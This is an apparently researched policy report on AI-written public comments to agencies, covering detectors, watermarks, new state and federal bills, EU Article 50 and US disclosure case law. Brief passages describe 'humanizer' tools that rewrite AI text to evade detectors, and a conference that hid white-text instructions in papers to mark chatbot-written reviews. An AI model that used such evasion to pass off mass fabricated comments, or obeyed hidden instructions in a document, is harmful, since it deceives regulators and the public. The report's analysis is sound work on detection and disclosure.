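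Before applying the label, an agency should therefore look for other evidence of an organiser, such as the platform that sent the comments, their timing or a consultant's own publicity. At South Coast, the language of the emails helped raise suspicions, but public records and Klink's account of his success identified the campaign. None of this shows whether an individual sender read the letter, so even with a correct label, the agency would not know how many of the 20,000 people meant what their emails said.

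### What the new rules would regulate

Legislators and agencies have responded to different parts of the problem.

| Response | What it regulates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1159 | Who counts as a participant, and false claims that a person took part | Signed on September 30; should take effect in January 2027 |
| Federal bill H.R. 9643 | How agencies check, label and post comments | Approved by a House committee in July; not law |
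| Repair of the Regulations.gov counter | What the public total includes | Done in September |
| Administrative Conference's request for comments | Nothing yet | Issued on October 26 |
| Fees and rate limits | The cost and number of submissions | Considered or used in some other countries |

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced California's SB 1159 in February 2026, and it passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), a legislative tracking page that reproduces the text. The bill amends state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review so that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A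 separate section forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person submitted something or appeared before an agency.

The new definition would probably have made no difference at South Coast, because the emails carried people's names and the organisers were people and companies, which the law still counts as persons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no agency treats AI as a person, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

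The ban on false representation comes closer to covering what the three residents described, but it has gaps. An organiser who buys names from a supplier that invented the consent, as happened in the net neutrality docket, might not be "knowingly" misrepresenting anyone. Someone who pastes a human-written paragraph under strangers' names has not used AI, so the ban does not cover them. The section also sets no penalty of its own.

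Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. California requires large AI companies to provide these tools, but the committee describes them as covering audio, images and video, so they may be of little use for written comments. Whether any software can reliably recognise AI text is a separate problem.

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that officials would have to decide which comments were human without clear criteria, and might have to question people to find out. California's open meeting law for local bodies lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. In June, the committee added the protection for personal use of AI, partly for people with disabilities. But the protection covers only a limited volume, and the law doesn't set a number. Someone who cannot write without AI may therefore have to show that sending fifty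 letters to a city council is "ordinary participation", while someone who writes fifty by hand would not.

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced a federal bill, the Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643), in July 2026. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version on July 22 by 24 votes to 19, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. The committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that Higgins told members his concern dated from before AI, when staff noticed identical comments from false profiles.

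The House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), in the version he introduced, would require agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and publish a policy on handling mass and computer-generated comments. A comment would count as computer-generated if software, rather than a person, "primarily" produced its substance. The resident's letter would probably not qualify, because its three main points came from her. The bill would not ban computer-generated comments or require agencies to ignore them.

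The bill's definition of mass comments includes "substantively identical" ones, so it could cover AI variants that make the same argument in different words. An agency would still have to recognise them. It could then post a single copy with a count, which would keep the docket readable but could hide an honest commenter's contribution. If the resident added her sentence about power cuts to an association's letter, the agency might post someone else's version. The agency would still have to consider hers, but her neighbours, reporters and the association's opponents would not see it in the docket.

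The human check is also a weak test for this kind of campaign, because an organiser's employee can pass it. Schmitz and colleagues add that CAPTCHA puzzles no longer reliably tell people from software.

The government removed the question that let people inflate the comment total on Regulations.gov, then relabelled the total on September 10 to make clear that it includes comments the agency has not published. It left the old totals in place. Marcum and Haddad found a maintenance order for one model of Airbus Canada aircraft that still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated the number, but could think of no other explanation.

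A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have an innocent cause, such as an agency posting sample letters to represent mass campaigns. In October, an EPA rule on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and the agency had posted 47 such sample letters.

The repair makes the count harder to fake, but AI variants still count separately because each one is a real submission. It may also put honest organisers at a disadvantage. The Administrative Conference favours a single letter with many signatures, but with the question gone from the form, such a letter presumably adds one to the total, while 20,000 separate AI letters add 20,000. An organiser who wants a large number for the newspapers now has a reason to choose the AI letters, which are worse for the agency.

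In October 2026, the Administrative Conference asked for comments on how agencies process what the public sends them. The request imposes no duties, but agencies could use the answers to compare ways of sorting varied letters before Congress chooses one.

Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement has always relied on "some friction, some effort" to show that people care, and that AI can reduce the effort to nothing. A fee would restore some of that friction. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. But a fee that deters a poor resident is trivial for an organiser. At a dollar a comment, the South Coast campaign would have cost about $20,000 more, which a well-funded industry could easily pay.

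A limit of one comment per person would not stop the campaign either, since it already used thousands of names. Japanese authorities used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to block submissions to a consultation on energy policy. This can stop one computer from filing thousands of comments, but it can also block other people in the same household, office or library, who often share an address.

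Schmitz and colleagues prefer digital identity systems, which would let agencies enforce limits per person without charging anyone. They also warn that obstacles to filing are hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. An identity check would make false names harder to use but would also collect personal data from people who may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, suggested asking only for a ZIP code, which residents could easily provide, as could anyone with a marketing database.

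South Coast is considering a human check for all submissions. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser who wants prosecutors to investigate the campaign there, worries that such safeguards will discourage real people from commenting. A less burdensome step would be to email each person named on a comment a copy, with a simple way to disown it. Honest commenters would have nothing extra to do, and anyone whose name was used without permission could object before the vote. This would fail if the organiser supplied false email addresses, and the district's five replies from the 175 people it contacted suggest that many recipients would ignore the message.

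## Can a text show whether a person or a machine wrote it?

Readers usually can't tell, and two experiments from before ChatGPT suggest they already couldn't by 2020. Software has since become very good at recognising text that a language model wrote from start to finish, but it is less reliable when a person and a program share the writing.

### Two early experiments

In October 2019, the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* how he collected 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on them. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss looked through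 2,082 of them, picked the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and had a bot file them over four days. The website blocked his computer's address after 897 comments, so the bot sent the rest through Seattle and Frankfurt. The bot's comments made up 55 percent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss withdrew them all as soon as the comment period closed.

He then paid people online to guess which comments came from the bot. The 108 who passed a screening test judged 20 comments each and were right 49.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. They called 69 percent of the bot's comments human, and 67 percent of the others. Some real commenters looked like bots because they had made typing errors or left "[Insert Comment Here]" at the top of a form letter.

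The readers spent about 13 seconds on each comment, and Weiss had already discarded half of the machine-written comments he reviewed. His experiment shows that selected machine text could pass as human in a quick reading, and agency staff who know Medicaid might have been better at spotting it. But one person could make the selection quickly, and Weiss estimated that everything except the survey cost less than $100.

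In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether state legislators respond differently to letters written by people and by a machine. They had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on those letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators. They reported in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters. The gap was about 4 points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, and there was virtually none on gun control and health care.

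A reply is a rough measure of whether an office believed a person wrote the email, since it may answer anything that looks like a letter from a voter. A few legislators noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father. Current models rarely make errors like that.

People who regularly read the same kind of document do somewhat better. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked admissions staff at an American master's programme to rate how likely it was that AI had written each essay in a set. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but too unreliable for accusing anyone. The researchers also relied on a commercial detector to label the essays as AI or human.

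### How detectors work

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. The simplest kind uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is. After "my stove is my only heat when the power", a model will give "fails" a high probability and "sulks" a very low one. The detector averages log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability of each word given the words before it. Programs that write by choosing likely words tend to score high, and people tend to score lower because they use unlikely words more often. The detector labels a text as AI if its score is above a cut-off that someone has chosen.

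Later methods try to correct for some subjects being more predictable than others. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model might have used in the same places, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human writing and AI versions of the same material. They learn whatever patterns separate the two.

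Ordinary chatbots can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Among 9,687 English texts that people had certainly written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, so an agency could screen 20,000 letters of similar length for about $540.

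One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but others have also found low error rates. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 recent AI ones. That is a small sample, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of human writing would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 200 human texts.

The two products also sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, and they gave different answers on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram reported AI use and GPTZero did not. One of them must have been wrong each time, but the articles alone don't show which.

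Public comments may be harder to classify than these test documents because many are short. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words. The form letters in Balla's study of EPA campaigns averaged 223, and Weiss generated his bot's comments in samples of 75 to 100 words. Most detectors have a recommended minimum length, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), and the detection company Turnitin suggests 300 words. The same paper notes anecdotal reports of people and software mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

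It also points out that a conventional detector gives a verdict and a score but no checkable evidence, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source. Chatbots explain their verdicts and quote from the text, but their reasons can mislead. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned an early date. When the model used this argument on human ideas that AI had written up, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent.

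### People writing in a second language

People with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose common words. Language models also tend to produce likely words, so a simple detector can misclassify these people's writing as machine-generated. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers. The same detectors classified essays by American eighth-graders correctly almost every time. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the non-native writers' vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of their essays, so writers could lower their risk of a false accusation by having AI revise their work.

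Newer evidence suggests that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers, including many from before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly labeled anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of those older texts as AI, depending on the detector. Professional editing by humans raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate from 25 to 32 percent but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17 to 8 percent.

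The worst results came partly from badly placed cut-offs. A detector that used average word probability flagged 99.8 percent of the older manuscripts at its standard setting. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) applied the same basic method to peer reviews of scientific papers, but set the cut-off high enough to clear a sample of human-written ones. The detector then flagged no human reviews, but caught fewer than half of the reviews that newer models had written from scratch. An agency that moves the cut-off to protect honest commenters will let more AI text through, and only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error.

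GPTZero seems to be such a detector. Isley and colleagues ran it on essays from 7,462 applicants and counted only its most confident results. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions rounds before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and they found no sign of more false alarms for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. But these people were applying to a competitive master's programme, and their English was probably better than that of many people who would struggle to write to an agency. An agency would want to test any detector on pre-2022 comments, including those by people with limited English, before relying on it.

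### Why a small error rate can matter

Suppose the EPA receives 10,000 comments on wood stoves and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector catches 95 percent of the AI comments, which is 475, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,500 human comments, which is 95. People wrote about 17 percent of the 570 flagged comments.

| Share of human comments wrongly flagged | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
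|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 475 | About 1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The formula for the last column is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*], where *p* is the share of comments that AI wrote, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. The result depends on *p* as much as on the quality of the detector. If AI had written only 50 of the 10,000 comments, the detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be wrong about two-thirds of the comments it flagged.

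At the error rates Desai and colleagues measured, the EPA would wrongly flag about one person. But their rate of wrong flags comes from texts that people wrote entirely by themselves, and many commenters no longer write that way.

### Text that a person and a program both wrote

Saha and colleagues tested this middle ground by taking 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and having language models produce versions with different amounts of human input. The table gives the results for the harder part of their test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

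| How the review came about | Pangram called it AI | GPTZero called it AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 0% | 1% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |

Both products can also label a text "mixed", but the percentages count only the texts they labeled AI outright. The last row closely resembles the case of the resident's three-point letter. The models expanded points averaging 163 words into reviews of 679 words, and the detectors nearly always labeled those reviews AI. That label is mostly correct about the wording, but an agency that used it to judge whose opinion the letter expressed would be wrong about the resident.

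At the rate in the middle row, if 3,000 of the EPA's honest commenters had used AI only to polish their letters, Pangram might call about 93 of those letters AI. That is nearly as many false alarms as a 1 percent error rate would produce across all 9,500. When the researchers accepted every suggestion from the grammar tool Grammarly on 100 reviews, Pangram called none of them AI and 11 mixed. Translation was riskier. Pangram called at least 1 percent of reviews AI after the researchers translated them into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, which matters for a commenter who writes in her first language and has a program translate her letter into English.

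Polishing can also turn into writing without the user noticing. Models sometimes added new criticisms to a review when asked only to improve its language, especially if the user had also uploaded the paper under review or set a high word limit. A resident who uploads the EPA's proposal and asks for help with her grammar could get back arguments she never made, so she would need to check the content as well as the language.

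An organiser who wants to avoid detection can use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to look human. In the researchers' test, Pangram labelled 100 percent of the AI reviews as AI before one such product rewrote them. Afterwards, it labelled 45 percent as AI and 48 percent as mixed, and the openly available detectors missed all the rewritten reviews. Humanizers are a bad idea for honest writers, because running polished human reviews through the same product raised GPTZero's false alarm rate from 3 to 66 percent.

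### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's operator puts into text as the model writes it, so that software can later look for the pattern instead of judging the style. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from the "green" half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green words and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

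Suppose 70 percent of the words in a comment are green. Without the watermark, about half would be green by chance. A 200-word comment would have 70 percent or more green words by chance less than once in ten million times, but a 50-word comment would about once in 300. False alarms can therefore be extremely rare for a full-page letter, but not for a two-sentence one.

Watermarking works only if the company running the model adds the watermark and lets others test for it. An organiser can choose a model without one, or have a second program reword the letters until the watermark fades. European law includes requirements to mark AI output, but software would detect a watermark in the resident's letter as easily as in the organiser's.

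The recipient can also hide instructions for chatbots in the document people are responding to. Saha and colleagues describe how ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, did this with white text in the papers it sent to reviewers. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot, the review it wrote would contain a covert mark. The EPA could do the same with its proposed rules, but this would also catch people who had uploaded a long technical document because they needed help understanding it.

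### What the dockets show so far

The Technology Policy Institute's test of 144 comments to the Federal Communications Commission is one of the few attempts to measure AI use in actual filings. The detector Pangram rated 131 of the comments, or 91 percent, as fully human. It also scored overlapping sections of the comments and flagged 45 of 972 in a proceeding on telephone networks and 11 of 919 in one on satellites.

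These figures are weak evidence about mass campaigns. The comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which often have lawyers and want the agency to take up specific points. An organiser with a list of names would have little reason to send thousands of letters about satellite licensing. The institute also acknowledges that Pangram may have missed some AI text. A better test would cover a docket that drew tens of thousands of comments from individuals, such as the one on federal grants.

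Another approach is to look at what AI comments argue. In the DOCKET project, Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets and compared these comments with the ones people had sent. The table shows the figures for one OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini.

| Share of claims that... | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
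| Opposed it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Made a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argued from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Drew on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The models' comments also addressed 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while people's comments concentrated on 46 percent. The models matched the style of human comments much better than the content.

A mild, procedural comment with no personal story can't be assumed to come from AI, because many lawyers write that way. Personal experience is rare in human comments too, so its absence is almost no evidence of AI. The difference also comes partly from the researchers' prompt, which asked the models how each rule should change and so invited modifications. An organiser would ask for opposition and a story about a cold house. Even GPT-2 could write such a story, since one of the comments that Weiss filed came from a supposed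 diabetic whose daughter had high blood pressure. The DOCKET figures are more useful as a warning about what happens to a docket if many people let a model decide what to say.

### What a perfect detector would leave open

If the EPA had a detector that never made a mistake, it would flag both the letter the resident read before sending and the identical one she sent unread, even though she adopted only the first. It would clear the students' letters in Kreps and Kriner's experiment, although a group of undergraduates could not have been constituents of 7,200 legislators. It would also clear a human-written paragraph that someone had submitted as a comment under ten thousand strangers' names.

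Desai and colleagues tested whether the newest models could identify who came up with a text's ideas as well as who chose the words. When AI had written up a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person 99 percent of the time. Many of these texts began as complete human drafts, so ideas supplied as three short points might be harder to recognise. If the method worked on the resident's letter, it would show that a person had supplied the substance, which is much fairer to her than a label of "AI". But an organiser can also write three points and have a program turn them into 20,000 letters, and each would be classified as human ideas in AI prose, just as hers would.

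The same models can sometimes name the person. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It relies on having seen a lot of someone's writing, so the risk is small for a resident who has published nothing and greater for a scientist who comments anonymously on her employer's industry. An agency that screens comments with a chatbot would have to make sure that staff asked it only whether AI had written them.

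Steve Balla told Nextgov/FCW that the law does not direct agencies to respond to comments according to who sent them. A detector's result matters little for a technical argument that the EPA can check itself. The quickest way to check the resident's account of her own house is to ask her. A detector could help staff decide whom to contact first, especially if it flagged thousands of letters that arrived together. If it wrongly flagged the resident's comment, she would have to answer an email, but her comment would stay in the docket.

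## When can the law make people disclose that a machine wrote or sent a message?

Lawmakers can require people to say when they have used AI, instead of trying to recognise AI text. In the United States, a law can probably make an automated account identify itself, at least when it is selling something, but a law requiring the resident to reveal that a program had helped with her letter would probably fail. The European Union (EU) has gone further, but it puts the duties on AI companies and professional users, not private individuals.

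### California's bot law

California passed the best-known American law of this kind in 2018. Under the law, as reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 17940*, an online account counts as a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of what it posts or does is "not the result of a person".

Soon after the law passed, ABTL (2019), a California lawyers' association, published an article noting that the meaning of these phrases remained open. If any human cause were enough, almost no account would be a bot, because a person sets up each one. The definition makes more sense if a post counts as the result of a person only when a person decided on that particular post. On that reading, an account is not a bot if the resident reads AI-drafted posts and then publishes them herself, but it probably is one if her agent runs it on a standing instruction. The word "substantially" could also let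 operators avoid the definition by writing a fair share of the posts by hand.

Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, running a bot without a label is illegal only if the operator intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The operator must also be trying to deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to bring about a sale or "to influence a vote in an election". An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break this law.

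Suppose Californians were voting on a ballot measure about wood stoves, and an organiser ran 500 automated accounts that posed as residents and told made-up stories about cold houses. The organiser would have to disclose that the accounts were bots. If the same accounts sent the same stories to the EPA about a proposed rule, the law would not apply, because it covers only sales and elections.

A later bill, AB 410, would have dropped some of these limits. It would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked what they were, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

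The version of the bill in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 410* (2025) also changed the definition of a bot to an automated account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and for which "substantially all" of the posts are the output of generative AI. This definition depends on what produced the words, whereas the 2018 law depends on whether a person was behind the posts. If the resident read and approved every AI-drafted post on her account, only the word "automated" would keep it from counting as a bot.

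Newer state laws mostly protect people who talk to chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to regularly remind minors that they are talking to a machine, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI if a customer clearly asks. Maine requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot they could mistake for a human. None of these laws requires anyone to label a comment on a proposed rule. California's SB 1159 comes closer because it forbids false claims that a person took part, but it doesn't require a label either.

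### Europe's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed some other parts of the Act but kept that date, according to the law firm COBALT. The one exception was that companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the duty to put hidden marks in AI output. All the duties described here now apply.

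Under the first duty, companies that provide AI systems must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, exclude cases in which a person passes the AI's output on to someone else. The resident's letter is therefore outside this duty even if a program wrote every sentence, but an agent that emails an official directly is covered. The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, although Article 50 mentions only the first.

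The same companies must also mark AI output in a way that software can detect. They need not mark "standard editing", which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content without generating anything new. Its examples are grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. If a resident wrote a letter in Polish and had a program translate it into German, the letter would therefore not need a mark. Companies must mark rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning, and they would also have to mark a page that a program generated from three points.

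The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for a watermark in any plain text of more than 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model produces), or about 150 English words. This would cover a typical form letter but not a two-sentence comment. Companies that sign the code must provide a way to check for their marks. Because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, companies may limit those checks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods work as well.

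The remaining duty is the only one that requires a visible label on text. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics or environmental protection. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

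The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts, so skimming does not count as review. The resident probably could not meet this standard for any technical claims in her letter. She does not have to, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The exemption covers her even if she sends the letter without reading it.

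A professional organiser would find the exception for reviewed text hard to use. Suppose a lawyer checks one letter about the stove deadline, and an AI program then turns it into 20,000 versions with different household details. The lawyer's review no longer counts, because the AI made substantive changes after the approval. To avoid labelling every letter, the organiser would need someone to review all 20,000 and would have to publish contact details for whoever was responsible for them. Fines for violating Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller businesses face lower limits.

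This duty may not cover public comments. The Commission excludes private correspondence, and a comment might count as that because it is addressed to an agency. But the comment gives an opinion on environmental protection, and anyone can read it once the agency posts it online. An organiser who expected the agency to post the comments would have trouble arguing that they were private.

The table assumes that European law does cover posted comments, and that the resident and the organiser are writing about a European proposal.

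| Case | California's bot law | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI corrects the resident's grammar | No disclosure | No disclosure and no mark |
| AI writes her letter from three points | No disclosure | She discloses nothing; the AI company marks the text |
| A professional organiser sends AI letters under a list of names | No disclosure, because nothing is for sale and there is no election | The organiser labels the letters or has them properly reviewed; the AI company marks the text |
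| An agent writes to officials on a standing instruction | No disclosure, for the same reason | The AI company designs the agent to identify itself and marks the text |

Even in Europe, the label would not show who was paying. If a stove manufacturers' association hired the organiser but took no part in deciding how to use AI, it would have no duty under this part of the Act. Readers would learn that a machine had written the letters, but they would probably learn more from the sponsor's name.

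### Leaflets, badges and signatures

American courts were ruling on similar disclosure duties long before AI. *Talley v. California* (1960) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required every leaflet to carry the names and addresses of the people who had written, printed or distributed it. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets urging a boycott of shops whose suppliers discriminated against minority workers. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the Court's opinion that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise the authorities only anonymously. The city said the ordinance was meant to catch fraud and libel, but it covered all leaflets.

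*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is closer to the resident's case. Margaret McIntyre wrote leaflets on her home computer opposing a school tax. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Court ruled for her, treating an author's name as part of a document's content, which the author is free to include or leave out. It required the state to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to an overriding interest. It distinguished lobbyists, whom the government can require under *Harriss* to report their spending.

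If McIntyre could leave out her own name, a state would have difficulty explaining why she had to mention her software. Unlike a name, a note that a program helped with the sentences doesn't help readers judge the writer's motives or find someone to hold responsible. The state could answer that a note about AI exposes nobody to retaliation, which was one of the main reasons for protecting anonymous authors. That would make the rule easier to defend than Ohio's name requirement, but the rule would still force a private citizen to add something to her political message.

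In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court struck down a Colorado law that required people who gathered signatures for ballot measures to wear badges with their names on them. The badge identified them just as they were trying to persuade strangers, some of whom might be hostile. The Court saw less of a problem with requiring each of them to attach a signed statement, with a name and address, to the finished petition. Colorado could still require the measures' sponsors to report how much they spent on gathering signatures.

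People who sign petitions have less protection. Opponents of a Washington State law on domestic partnerships had collected signatures to put it to a public vote, and they wanted to keep the signers' names secret. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court ruled 8–1 that the state could generally release the names. Officials normally checked only 3 to 5 percent of signatures, so publication could help people find forgeries and mistakes. Signers could still seek an exception if they showed a reasonable probability of threats or harassment.

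This decision gives an agency some support for checking the names in the organiser's campaign, but a valid petition forces a public vote, and 20,000 comments have no such legal effect. Washington also wanted to know whether each signer was a real, eligible voter, and for that it did not need to know who had drafted the petition or what tools they had used.

### Forced labels

The government has more freedom to require statements in advertising. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio punish him for the omission. A state may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what is on offer if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and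 not unduly burdensome.

The Supreme Court limited compelled disclosure in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to display a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed clinics that opposed abortion had to display a notice that they had no licence. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The first notice was not about the clinics' own services, and abortion was a controversial topic. The second was factual, but California had not shown that it was needed. It was also burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

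In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez applied these limits to AI. Christopher Kohls had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice. California's law against deceptive election material exempted parody only if it carried a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Mendez found in October 2024 that a label of that size would fill Kohls' whole screen and obscure the joke. He concluded that the rule would fail even under the more lenient test for advertising, and he made his ruling against the law permanent in August 2025.

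The decision might allow a smaller label, because the size was a large part of the problem. But it shows that judges may examine an AI label on political speech carefully even when the material imitates a real person, which a letter about a wood stove does not do.

### Labels and readers' trust

Some evidence suggests that readers draw the wrong conclusion from an AI label. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants reacted this way because they assumed the label meant that AI had written everything without supervision.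 A label saying only "AI" could lead an official to make the same mistake about the resident's letter.

Labels also seem to do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the argument did not significantly change this effect, although nearly all of them believed the label. This is compatible with the result for headlines, because readers have to take a headline on trust but can weigh an argument's reasons for themselves.

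More precise labels may help a little. The EU offers separate icons for text that AI generated and text that it modified. Bontcheva and colleagues report that users in several member states found the icons clearer when they included a word such as "modified". The study tested whether people noticed and understood the icons, so it cannot show whether the icons helped them judge the text better. The resident's letter would also be hard to fit into either category, because she supplied the points but did not write most of the sentences.

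### Why automated accounts are easier to regulate

A law that requires bots to be labeled as automated places little burden on people. The operator can still publish the same message and remain anonymous, because "this account is automated" doesn't name anyone. But a law that requires people to disclose writing aids would make the resident add a statement to her own letter that is likely to lower readers' opinion of it.

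The government also has a better reason to regulate bots, because bots can deceive readers about how many people are speaking. If an organiser runs 500 accounts as 500 neighbours, a label corrects the false impression. The resident doesn't mislead readers about the number of speakers, even if they are wrong about who composed her sentences.

An automated account is also easier to define than AI-assisted writing. California's definition has some doubtful cases, but most people know whether they or their software decided to publish a post. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a corrected comma to a letter the sender never read. The EU had to distinguish minor polishing from paraphrasing, and the Commission says some of these decisions must be made case by case. A company can hire lawyers to make them, but a resident who is unsure whether her message needs a label might add one unnecessarily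 or decide not to write at all.

A law against knowingly submitting false evidence would cover an organiser's letter about an invented grandmother with no heating, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and would not affect the resident. Supporters of a broader rule can point out that AI makes evidence easier to invent, and that officials would know to check a labelled letter. But an organiser willing to invent the grandmother will probably leave off the label too.

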